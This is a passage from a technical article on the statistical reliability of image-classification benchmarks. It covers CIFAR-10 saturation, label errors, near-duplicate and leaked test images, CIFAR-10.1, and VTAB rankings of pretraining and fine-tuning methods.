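Rounding could account for most of DINOv3's lead. A score of 99.6% can mean anything from 9,955 to 9,964 correct images, and 99.5% anything from 9,945 to 9,954. DINOv3 might therefore be ahead by anywhere from 1 to 19 images. Publishing the number of mistakes would remove this uncertainty.

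The probe's settings also affect scores, especially λ, the penalty on large weights. Radford and colleagues tuned λ for each model and dataset. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), whose datasets include CIFAR-10, fixes λ and rescales every feature to the same variance before fitting. Both procedures are reasonable, but the same backbone could easily score a tenth of a point higher under one than under the other.

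*geo-eval-harness* (2026) measured how evaluation choices affect the scores of frozen models on geospatial images. Across 41 penalty settings, accuracy varied by 11.7 to 38.5 points for five models on five datasets. That range exaggerates the practical problem, because the settings cover nine orders of magnitude and nobody would choose the worst of them. Normalising the input images is more worrying, because it changed scores by more than the 1.2 points separating the five best models. Replacing the linear probe with a nearest-neighbour classifier also reordered the models (Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.60). These figures don't carry over directly to CIFAR-10, where scores can vary much less, but a change of a tenth of a point is enough to alter the order there.

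When people train whole networks, accuracy also varies with the random seed, which fixes choices such as the starting weights and the order of the images. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds. Accuracies around 90.5% were as common as accuracies around 91.0%, so two runs of the same method could easily differ by half a point.

However, the higher-scoring runs may not have produced better networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) also found pairs of seeds whose CIFAR-10 accuracy differed by more than a percentage point. The study trained many networks that differed only in their seeds, then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images to check whether the seeds that did better on one half also did better on the other. It concluded that the variation is almost entirely noise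 from the limited size of the test set, and that the networks hardly differ in real quality.

For frozen backbones, the pretraining seed doesn't matter when choosing between two released checkpoints, because their weights are fixed. The probe adds little randomness, since regularised logistic regression has a single best solution. The seed does matter when judging whether DINOv3's training method is better than PE-core's, because there is only one large network from each to compare. Pretraining either again with another seed might give a slightly different score, and few people have the compute to check this at seven billion weights.

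Repeating the training with different seeds doesn't capture all the chance variation in a model's score. Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A fixed classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, so it has no prediction noise, but its score still depends on which images are in the test set. Error bars based only on different seeds omit data noise because every run is tested on the same 10,000 images.

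### A saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turned the idea of saturation into a number. Their index compares the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, with the $k$-th best, $s_k$, where $k$ is normally 5. It first replaces the number of test items with a smaller "effective" number,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5 \text{ by default,}$$

and then calculates the standard error of the difference without pairing:

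$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{v_1 + v_k}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad v_i = s_i(1-s_i)$$

Dividing the gap by this standard error gives $R_{\text{norm}} = (s_1 - s_k)/SE_\Delta$, and the index is

$$S_{\text{index}} = \exp(-R_{\text{norm}}^2)$$

The index is 1 when the top scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call values below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and above 0.9 very high.

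The default setting replaces the number of test items with its square root when calculating standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full numbers, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would rarely count as saturated.

They did not calculate the index for any image benchmark. The values below were calculated by applying their formulas to the published scores of the nine frozen models. The best and fifth-best scores are 99.6% and 99.5% on CIFAR-10, and 96.0% and 94.5% on CIFAR-100. Both test sets have 10,000 images.

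| Benchmark | Effective test size | Standard error (points) | $R_{\text{norm}}$ | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 (default) | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.99 | very high |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 (full) | 0.095 | 1.06 | 0.33 | moderate |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 (default) | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.78 | high |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 (full) | 0.30 | 4.99 | practically 0 | very low |

CIFAR-10 is more saturated than CIFAR-100 whether saturation is calculated as if each benchmark had 100 test images, which is the default, or with the full test set. But the choice greatly affects the saturation categories. With the same models and scores, CIFAR-100 goes from high saturation under the default to very low with the full test set. Its top-five gap is then five standard errors, far too large to be explained by chance in which images were chosen.

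Akhtar and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their data. Changing from the default to the full test size mostly preserved the order of their 60 benchmarks (Spearman's rho = 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring a particular one saturated.

The categories also don't match the usual threshold for statistical significance. A gap of 1.96 standard errors gives an index of about 0.02, so at full size the unpaired test can't separate the first model from the fifth when the index is higher than that. CIFAR-10's "moderate" 0.33 is well above it. Akhtar and colleagues rate saturation as low on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for language models, and credit it with strong discriminative power. Yet its $R_{\text{norm}}$ at the default setting is 1.23, which by their own criterion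 makes the top five models statistically alike. With all 2,500 questions counted, $R_{\text{norm}}$ would be about 8.7, which would support their assessment.

Because the published scores are rounded, they don't determine the full-size index. They are consistent with DINOv3 leading the fifth-best model on CIFAR-10 by one image, which would give an index of 0.99, or by 19 images, which would give 0.02. The default index stays above 0.95 in either case, but only because it is too coarse to reflect the difference.

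A high index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions for language models, has an index of 0.99, but its top scores are only about 79%. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) also considers the best score, which helps tell the two apart. Among benchmarks with a high index, the mathematics benchmarks have top scores close to 100%, while most writing benchmarks have top scores well below the maximum. CIFAR-10 resembles the mathematics benchmarks, with top scores also close to 100%.

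### What makes benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks for language models and looked for properties associated with saturation. Using the default setting, they rated saturation as high or very high in 29 benchmarks, including 14 rated very high. That is nearly half, but the estimate is loose because so many benchmarks change category under other settings.

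Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released within the previous two years. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that considered many properties. The researchers suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test. Their data can't establish this, and models would also catch up with old tests simply by getting better.

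The other consistent predictor was test set size. Larger test sets had lower indices, partly because the formula itself gives them smaller standard errors. Using more test items is still sensible, as the calculations for McNemar's test show.

Keeping test questions private did not seem to protect a benchmark. Public and private benchmarks had similar indices, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a real benefit. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice also made no clear difference. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age.

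The study covered only text benchmarks, so its findings are at most a hint about CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 dates from 2009, which makes it much older than the oldest benchmark in the study, which was nine and a half years old. Its test images and labels have been public the whole time.

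## Cleaning or replacing the CIFAR-10 test set

Researchers can change CIFAR-10's test set while keeping its ten classes. Between 2018 and 2021, different groups looked for wrong labels, replaced test images that nearly duplicate training images, and collected a new test set. They tested these changes on networks much weaker than today's frozen backbones, so the effect on current models has to be estimated.

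### Wrong labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten well-known datasets for wrong labels. Paying people to check every image would have cost too much, so they used a method called confident learning to pick out images whose labels looked wrong.

The method needs a network's predictions for test images whose labels it has not learned. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a VGG network, an older convolutional design, on the training images. They then fine-tuned it on part of the test set and collected its predictions for the rest, rotating the parts until every image had a prediction. For each class $j$, the method calculates the average probability that the network gives to $j$ on the images labelled $j$:

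$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j; x)$$

The method counts an image with some other label as a probable $j$ if the network gives $j$ a probability of at least $t_j$. This threshold is higher for classes the network usually recognises with confidence. The method rescales the number of such images to match the class sizes and uses the result to estimate how many labels are wrong. It then flags that many images, starting with those where the probability of another class exceeds that of the given label by the most.

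"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" flagged 275 CIFAR-10 test images as possibly mislabelled. For each image, five crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the given label, a label suggested by a neural network, both or neither. An image counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported the given label. This left 54 errors, or 0.54% of the test set. A majority chose the network's suggestion for 18 of them, including a frog labelled "cat", and neither label for 4. The workers reached no majority on the other 32.

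Correcting or removing these labels did not change the order of the models. The study is better known for finding that VGG-11 would overtake the larger VGG-19 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images rose by five percentage points. The researchers simulated this by removing correctly labelled images at random, which raises the share of the 18 correctable ones. That share starts at 0.2%, so raising it by five points means shrinking the test set to about 350 images.

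The reversal depends entirely on those 18 images. VGG-11 gives the corrected class for 12 of them and VGG-19 for 7. With a lead of five images, the p-value of an exact paired test can't fall below 0.06. VGG-11 and VGG-19 are also only two of the 13 networks compared. The evidence from ImageNet is much stronger, because it has 1,428 correctable images. The small ResNet-18 gives the corrected class for 82% of them and the much larger NASNet for 66%, although NASNet is far more accurate overall. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn the systematic mistakes of the people who labelled the data.

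### Scoring above the share of correct labels

If 54 of the 10,000 test labels are wrong, a model that classified every image correctly would score 99.46%. Siméoni and colleagues report 99.6% for DINOv3, or about 40 mistakes, so it must agree with at least 14 or so of the 54 labels confirmed as errors.

This agreement has several possible explanations. Up to two of the five workers may have supported the given label on the 32 images without a majority, so many of those labels may be defensible. The probe also learns from 50,000 training labels produced in the same way as the test labels, so if the student labellers tended to misclassify a certain kind of picture, the probe can learn to do the same. Some of the matches may also be due to chance.

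The share of correct labels is therefore not a strict ceiling on accuracy. If only the 22 labels that a majority of workers rejected in favour of another answer are wrong, a model that always named the right class would score 99.78%, and at least 18 of DINOv3's mistakes would be on correctly labelled images. But there may be more wrong labels, because the workers saw only the flagged images. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they judged 16% of the labels wrong. CIFAR-10 is probably much cleaner, but an error rate of 0.5% among its unflagged images would add about 49 wrong labels.

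*When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (Pang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) later reached different counts by combining four vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, with two label-checking tools and the original labels. It found 38 wrong labels in the CIFAR-10 test set and 1,325 images that might deserve an additional label. The second figure is not a count of errors, because any two of the vision-language models could together add a label, and the models' estimated accuracy on a sample of 100 images was only 65% to 82%. Pang and colleagues say that extra labels on CIFAR-10 often reflect uncertainty about the picture rather than a second object.

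More rounds of checking may not settle which labels are correct. ImageNet's labels have been checked several times, and *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that the corrected labels from different papers are inconsistent.

### Near-duplicates in the training set

A network can classify a test image correctly because it memorized a nearly identical training image. For *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and used its features to find the most similar training image for each test image. One annotator checked the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row.

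The annotator found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 duplicates within the test set, together 3.25% of the test images. None was an exact copy. Most pairs came from the same photograph with altered colour, position or scale, and some showed different but very similar scenes. In CIFAR-100, duplicates affected 10% of the test images.

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with other pictures from Tiny Images and called the new versions ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. The error rates of six convolutional networks rose by an average of about 0.4 points on ciFAIR-10 and 2.7 points on ciFAIR-100. The networks' ranking stayed the same on ciFAIR-100. On ciFAIR-10, a wide residual network and a DenseNet swapped places, but their scores had differed by only one image on the original test set.

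Memorised duplicates explain only part of the increase in error rate on ciFAIR-10. ResNet-110 made no mistakes on the test images with training duplicates, so deleting those images would have raised its error rate from 5.26% to about 5.4%. On ciFAIR-10 it was 5.77%, or 51 more mistakes than on CIFAR-10. Since at most 325 images had changed, ResNet-110 must have misclassified at least 15% of the replacements. The replacements were evidently harder than the average CIFAR-10 image, although the researchers had inspected each one to avoid introducing a bias.

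Switching to ciFAIR-10 would probably change DINOv3's score very little. At its present error rate, the model would make one or two mistakes on the 325 new images, or about four if its error rate on them were three times as high.

The number of duplicates depends on how a duplicate is defined. Recht and colleagues counted about 800 in 2018, or 8% of the test set. They inspected the ten nearest training images under each of two similarity measures and accepted any pair that showed the same object in the same pose. *Datamodels* (2022) used estimates of how each training image affects a network's predictions to look for pairs from the same scene. It notes that its definition differs slightly from Barz and Denzler's.

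### A new test set

Recht and colleagues built CIFAR-10.1, a new test set, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its search term in Tiny Images and kept the 25 most common terms for each class. One researcher took the role of the original student labellers, looking at the existing CIFAR-10 images for each term and then choosing new ones according to the original instructions, about 9,000 in all. A second researcher removed unclear or unsuitable images. The team then sampled about 2,000 images, matching CIFAR-10's proportions of search terms, and replaced near-duplicates. They ran no classifiers on the images until the set was finished.

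Every model did worse on the new images. The table shows some of Recht and colleagues' 2019 results, in per cent.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| VGG-15 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
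| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |

The order of these six models is the same on both sets, and the full ranking changed little apart from some reshuffling among models with nearly equal scores. A straight line describes the relationship well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%$$

So each point gained on the old test set was worth about 1.7 points on the new one.

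To explain the drop, Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's error rates on the old images $S$ and the new images $S'$ into three gaps. $D$ and $D'$ are the populations from which the two sets came:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

Chance can't explain drops this large. The adaptivity gap would arise if years of tuning had fitted models to the old test images. Recent models, which had the most tuning, should then have lost more accuracy than old ones, but they lost less. That leaves the distribution gap, and the researchers concluded that the new pictures are slightly harder. The difference is hard to detect. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) states that people are equally accurate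 on both sets, and adding half of the new images to the training data raised a VGG network's accuracy on the other half by less than half a percentage point.

The new test set's harder images widen the gaps between models' scores, but its smaller size makes each score less precise. Shake-Shake with Cutout leads Wide ResNet-28-10 by 1.2 points on the old set and 3.3 on the new one. However, the z-score in an unpaired test falls from about 4.6 to 3.7, so the wider gap is slightly weaker evidence that the two models differ in accuracy.

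Later results suggest that the line doesn't hold for pretrained models. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) tested classifiers trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, and they scored higher on CIFAR-10.1 than their CIFAR-10 accuracy would predict. If the same is true of the 2025 backbones, their scores will be closer together on the new images than the formula implies. The comparison of nine frozen models did not include CIFAR-10.1. If two of them scored around 98% on it, their scores would have to differ by about 0.9 points for an unpaired test to separate them, compared with about 0.2 points on the original set.

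### Test images in the pretraining data

ciFAIR-10 removes overlap with CIFAR-10's own training set. A frozen backbone may also have seen test images during pretraining, since both came from the web. To check for this, researchers turn every image into a feature vector, search the pretraining data for close matches to each test image, and compare accuracy with and without the matched images.

In 2021, Radford and colleagues measured the overlap between CLIP's training data and 35 evaluation datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it shifted overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) notes that CIFAR-100 was among the datasets where overlap helped CLIP. A shift of 0.1 points is negligible on most benchmarks, but it equals DINOv3's lead over PE-core on CIFAR-10.

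Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched LAION, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for test images from five datasets. They found 1.8% to 10.7% of each dataset's images there, counting near-identical pictures. A CLIP-type model trained on LAION correctly classified 67.7% of the matched ImageNet images and 53.5% of the others. Removing the matches from the test set lowered its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

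This comparison may exaggerate the effect of overlap, because pictures that people copy around the web may also be easier to classify. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that the two groups of images might differ, but *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises their analysis for assuming they don't.

Duplicate detectors also miss copies and raise false alarms. Ramos and colleagues set a strict threshold that caught every unaltered copy in a trial but only 16% of altered ones. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) used a looser threshold, which produced 1,195 candidate pairs. Manual inspection confirmed only 15 overlapping images among 25,417, and removing them hardly changed the scores.

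CIFAR-10 is particularly awkward because its images are 32-pixel versions of web photographs, and a pretraining collection might contain the full-size originals. Ramos and colleagues tested their detector on images shrunk to 128 pixels but no smaller, and they did not test it on CIFAR-10.

If a company keeps its pretraining images private, as OpenAI does with CLIP's, outsiders can't search them for copies of test images. Developers can filter their own data, as *FineVision* (2025) did by comparing a training collection with 66 benchmarks, and as Meta did for DINOv2, but when the data is private, users have to trust the developer. ciFAIR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 don't solve this problem, because their new images come from the same old web collection as CIFAR-10's. Test photographs taken after the pretraining data was gathered would rule out copies.

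Removing copies still leaves similar images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) started from a deduplicated version of LAION and removed the images most similar to an ImageNet test set. This lowered accuracy more than removing random or dissimilar images did. However, learning from similar images is a legitimate part of pretraining, and there is no reason for a benchmark to penalise it.

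### How far repairs could separate frozen models

Correcting a label changes the gap between two models only if they give different answers for that image. So finding every correction that could affect the order of the eight leading models would require checking only the images that at least one of them gets wrong, which number at most about 470. At five seconds per image, the time Northcutt and colleagues allowed their workers, one person could check them in 40 minutes. The results might show that DINOv3's lead comes from matching wrong labels, or that its true lead is larger than ten images. But the test set would still have only 10,000 images, and a reliable test of a 0.1-point difference would probably need at least 16,000.

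Adding CIFAR-10.1 would bring the test set to only about 12,000 images. Because Tiny Images has been withdrawn, a larger set would need a new source, and its images might differ from CIFAR-10's in ways that are hard to control.

Another option is to keep the test images and reduce the number of training labels. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) trained networks from scratch on 500 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on ciFAIR-10. The same network scored about 46% with typical default settings and 58% with well-chosen ones, so the task can still separate training methods. Reducing labels would probably be much less effective at separating strong frozen backbones. Without any labels, TURTLE comes within about one point of a fully trained probe, so even removing every label leaves little room for differences.

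## The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark: nineteen tasks with 1,000 labels each

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, or VTAB, also limits the number of labels, but it replaces CIFAR-10's ten classes with 19 very different tasks. Some are ordinary photo classification, while others require counting the objects in a picture or estimating how far away a car is. A Google team designed VTAB to compare methods of pretraining, but most recent papers use it to compare methods of fine-tuning. A VTAB score from 2026 therefore usually measures something different from one published in 2019.

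### The idea and the rules

According to Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, a pretrained network has learned a good representation of images if it can adapt to varied, unseen tasks from few examples. They write this as an expected value:

$$\text{score}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim P}\big[\text{accuracy of } A(D_T^n) \text{ on task } T\big]$$

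$A$ is the whole learning method, usually a pretrained network plus a way of adapting it. $D_T^n$ is a set of $n$ labelled examples of task $T$, and $P$ covers all tasks that a person can solve just by looking. Nobody can draw tasks at random from $P$, so the benchmark uses 19 hand-picked tasks.

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Natural (7) | Caltech101, CIFAR-100, DTD, Flowers, Pets, SUN397, SVHN (house numbers) |
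| Specialised (4) | EuroSAT and Resisc45 (land seen from above), Patch Camelyon (tissue samples), Retinopathy (retina scans) |
| Structured (8) | CLEVR count and distance, dSprites location and orientation, SmallNORB azimuth and elevation, DMLab (distances in a 3D maze), KITTI (distance to the nearest vehicle) |

Six of the seven natural datasets are also among the twelve in the DINOv3 comparison. The other two groups have no counterpart there.

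The benchmark converts counts, distances and angles into classes. It divides KITTI's distances into four ranges, dSprites' horizontal positions into 16, and SmallNORB's viewing angles into 18 steps of 20 degrees. The same code can then run every task, but a wrong answer gets the same score whether it is off by one step or ten.

Each task has 1,000 labeled images, regardless of its number of classes. This gives an average of 500 images per class for Patch Camelyon, which has two classes, and about 2.5 for SUN397, which has 397. The standard split uses 800 images for training and 200 for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Researchers then retrain on all 1,000 images and test the model on the task's full test set. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the 19 accuracies.

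Two rules keep the tasks "unseen". Researchers may not pretrain on images from the 19 tasks, even without labels. They may choose the best settings for each task, but they must search the same range of settings on all of them. The main study tried every combination of two learning rates and two training lengths, for four runs per task.

According to an appendix, the team chose settings using each dataset's regular, larger validation set to reduce noise, so the published scores depend on more than 1,000 labels per task. The extra labels probably helped little, because there were only four settings to choose from.

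### Three tasks from image to score

The study's baseline is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet using all of its labels.

Pets, one of the natural tasks, uses photographs of cats and dogs, which the team resizes to 224 × 224 pixels. The team gives the network a new output layer for the 37 breeds and fine-tunes all its weights on 1,000 photographs, about 27 per breed. The network then classifies 89.1% of the 3,669 test photographs correctly, compared with 13.3% when it is trained from random weights.

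Patch Camelyon, a specialised task, involves detecting tumour tissue in small squares cut from scans of lymph nodes. After training on 1,000 examples, a pretrained network classifies 79.7% of 32,768 test squares correctly, compared with 73.5% without pretraining.

CLEVR count is a structured task in which the label is the number of objects in a computer-generated scene of simple shapes, with eight possible values. The pretrained network gets 41.8% of 15,000 test scenes right, and the one without pretraining gets 38.5%.

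Pretraining on ImageNet raises accuracy by about 76 points on pets, 6 on tissue and 3 on counting, and each task has equal weight in the mean score. The team also gave human raters 20 examples per class with no explanation, and the raters scored 99.0% on counting, 68.0% on tissue and 63.1% on pets. The raters worked under different conditions from the networks, so their scores show only that people can learn such tasks from examples.

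### What the original study found

Zhai and colleagues compared 18 methods, all with a ResNet-50 or a similar network. Seventeen were pretrained on ImageNet's images, with or without their labels, and one had no pretraining. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the methods, and its group means are calculated from the published scores for each task.

| Pretraining | Natural | Specialised | Structured | All 19 |
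|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 65.8 | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| VAE | 19.3 | 58.7 | 42.9 | 37.5 |
| BigBiGAN | 56.6 | 79.1 | 51.3 | 59.1 |
| Rotation | 53.3 | 78.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| ImageNet labels | 72.6 | 82.2 | 51.1 | 65.6 |
| Labels + Exemplar | 73.0 | 82.5 | 53.9 | 67.0 |
| Labels + Rotation | 73.1 | 83.3 | 54.8 | 67.5 |

VAE and BigBiGAN are generative methods, which learn to produce images. Rotation and Exemplar are self-supervised pretraining methods. Rotation trains a network to tell which way up a picture is, and Exemplar trains it to recognise distorted copies of the same picture.

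ImageNet labels helped most on the natural tasks, which resemble ImageNet. Their advantage over Rotation was 19 points on those tasks but less than 4 on the specialised tasks. On the structured tasks, Rotation had the highest mean of all 18 methods, even though it is pretrained without labels. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a network trained to name objects learns to ignore details such as position and angle, which the structured tasks test. This explanation fits the results, although they didn't test it directly.

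Testing on CIFAR-100 alone would have led to different conclusions. The network trained with labels scores 54.6% on it and Rotation scores 27.4%, which gives no indication that Rotation is better at anything. Labels alone also beat labels plus Rotation by 1.8 points on CIFAR-100, but labels plus Rotation leads by 2.0 points over all 19 tasks. About four-fifths of that lead comes from structured tasks. ImageNet accuracy wouldn't have been a fair test either, because many of the networks had trained on its labels.

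Self-supervision also made up for missing labels. The network averaged 61.6% with a tenth of ImageNet's labels. Adding the self-supervised Rotation task raised this to 64.8%, close to the 65.6% it reached with all the labels.

These scores are for fine-tuned networks, and frozen backbones can rank differently. With a linear classifier on frozen features, the discriminator of BigGAN, an image generator trained here with class labels, scored 42.5%, while Jigsaw, a self-supervised method based on shuffled image patches, scored 40.0%. After fine-tuning, Jigsaw scored 51.1% and the BigGAN discriminator scored 35.3%.

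The small label budget keeps some of the tasks informative. When the team repeated the study with full training sets, the networks with and without ImageNet pretraining both scored 100.0% on dSprites location and at least 99.8% on SmallNORB azimuth. With 1,000 labels the two networks differed by 7 and 12 points on these tasks. (A later suite of six datasets allows only a few labels per class.)

### Different tasks, different winners

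Models often rank differently on individual tasks than they do on the mean over all 19. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) evaluated 32 models on every task and compared each task's ranking with the overall one. Kendall's tau averaged about 0.60, which means that, ignoring ties, a typical task reverses the overall order of about one pair of models in five. For some tasks, including CLEVR distance, the correlation was negative. The natural, specialised and structured groups each had a different best model.

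Dehghani and colleagues call this a lottery because a method's reputation depends partly on whether the tasks a field has chosen happen to suit it. In the original study, ten of the 18 methods come first or joint first on at least one task. Labels plus Rotation beats labels plus Exemplar by about 0.6 points overall, but without dSprites, a set of simple white shapes that supplies two of the 19 tasks, labels plus Exemplar would lead by about 0.15 points.

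Averaging also gives some datasets more influence than others. CLEVR, dSprites and SmallNORB count twice because each supplies two tasks. Tasks with widely spread scores can also move the mean further. The 18 methods' scores span 82 points on Pets but only 14 on Retinopathy.

In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025) tested how certain the VTAB ranking is. For 16 models on the leaderboard, they simulated right and wrong answers to match the published accuracies, then resampled the test sets many times. The top model, labels plus Rotation, led labels plus Exemplar by 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.8. Both were clearly better than labels alone. When they rescaled every task to run from its lowest score to its highest, labels plus Exemplar led, though again not decisively. When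 they gave most of the weight to structured tasks, Rotation without labels ranked first, up from sixth on the plain mean.

Zhai and colleagues tried other ways of averaging the scores and found that the rankings changed little, with a tau of at least 0.87 against the ranking by plain mean. But tau is high partly because their 18 methods varied so widely, from 31.9% to 67.5%. The choice of average still matters for ranking the top two or three models.

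A good reply to the lottery argument is that a varied suite is supposed to produce disagreement. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare tasks to voters and point out that a suite whose tasks all rank models alike is effectively a single task. If every VTAB task had agreed with the mean, 18 of them would have been redundant. The disagreement is useful to someone building a robot arm, for example, who would want to know that Rotation does better on position and angle.

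However, Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores, including VTAB, and found that the more the tasks differ in how they rank models, the more easily trivial changes can reorder the final ranking. One such change is to replace some of a task's labels with random ones. This keeps the models in the same order on that task but shrinks the gaps between their scores, so the task has less effect on the final ranking.

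Disagreement between tasks is also useful only if it is reproducible. On CLEVR distance, the network without pretraining beat the one pretrained with labels, 54.8% to 52.5%. When Zhai and colleagues retested four networks with a much larger search for good settings, all four scored between 56.3% and 59.2%. Pretraining hardly helps on this task, so its odd ranking may owe more to tuning than to any real difference in how well the networks represent distance. *Position* (2026), a position paper on claims of record performance, notes a similar ambiguity when a method wins on few tasks, since the method may be weak or the tasks may conflict.

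The VTAB mean is a reasonable guide to which methods will do well when the task isn't yet known. Zhai and colleagues left out one task at a time and compared the ranking of 16 methods on that task with their ranking on the remaining tasks. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the Visual Decathlon, an earlier collection of ten datasets. A tau of 0.76 means that the two rankings disagree on the order of roughly one pair of methods in eight.

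### One backbone, many ways to fine-tune it

Papers from 2025 and 2026 that report VTAB-1k (the 1,000-label version) mostly compare parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, which adapt a pretrained network by training only a few weights. The best known, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a trained correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. If $W$ is 768 by 768, $B$ is 768 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 768, LoRA trains 12,288 weights instead of 589,824.

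The backbone is usually ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer with 86 million weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k. *FlexLoRA* (2026), *LOFT* (2026) and *SaMA* (2026) all use it, though *SaMA* concedes that neither the task nor the backbone is sophisticated. Among the exceptions, *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) fine-tunes several families of networks with 5 million to 630 million weights, and *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a small DINOv2. But a typical VTAB-1k table today ranks fine-tuning methods on one fixed checkpoint, so it doesn't help someone choose between pretrained models such as DINOv3 and PE-core.

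Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the fairest comparison of these methods in *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, because they tuned all of them with equal care. The table shows some of their results in per cent. BitFit trains only the network's bias terms, and Convpass inserts small convolutional layers. The overall score here is the mean of the three group means.

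| Method | Flowers | Pets | Retinopathy | SUN397 | dSprites location | SmallNORB azimuth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 98.9 | 89.3 | 74.6 | 53.2 | 16.2 | 17.3 | 61.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 97.4 | 85.8 | 73.6 | 36.8 | 68.5 | 31.0 | 70.0 |
| BitFit | 98.9 | 91.0 | 75.5 | 54.2 | 78.6 | 30.1 | 75.6 |
| LoRA | 99.1 | 90.5 | 75.7 | 55.5 | 86.6 | 33.4 | 76.5 |
| Convpass | 99.3 | 91.3 | 75.9 | 55.9 | 86.5 | 38.6 | 77.6 |

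The linear probe beats full fine-tuning by 16 points on SUN397 but trails it by 52 on dSprites location. Frozen features are evidently good enough for classifying scenes but contain little that a linear classifier can use to locate a shape. Full fine-tuning can overfit with only 1,000 images, which may explain its poor result on SUN397. The parameter-efficient methods do well on both tasks. *Collaborative Low-Rank Adaptation for Pre-Trained Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise found the linear probe last on average and full fine-tuning second to last.

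The thirteen parameter-efficient methods scored between 74.7% and 77.6% overall, leaving out one early method that scored 67.3%. Mai and colleagues conclude that the methods perform similarly when tuned properly, including simple ones like BitFit that earlier papers had rated inferior.

Flowers is the task nearest its ceiling. All but one of the thirteen methods score between 98.9% and 99.3%, and a linear probe does just as well. EuroSAT is next, at 94% to 96%.

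Pets and Retinopathy have also stopped separating the methods, though scores on neither are close to 100%. Pets scores range from 90.1% to 91.8%, which looks like stagnation, at least for this backbone. Retinopathy seems closer to a floor effect. Full fine-tuning scores exactly 73.6% on it in the table above, as do several very different networks in the 2019 study. A model would probably get the same score by giving every scan the most common label. If so, the best of the thirteen methods, at 76.3%, beats that baseline by less than three points.

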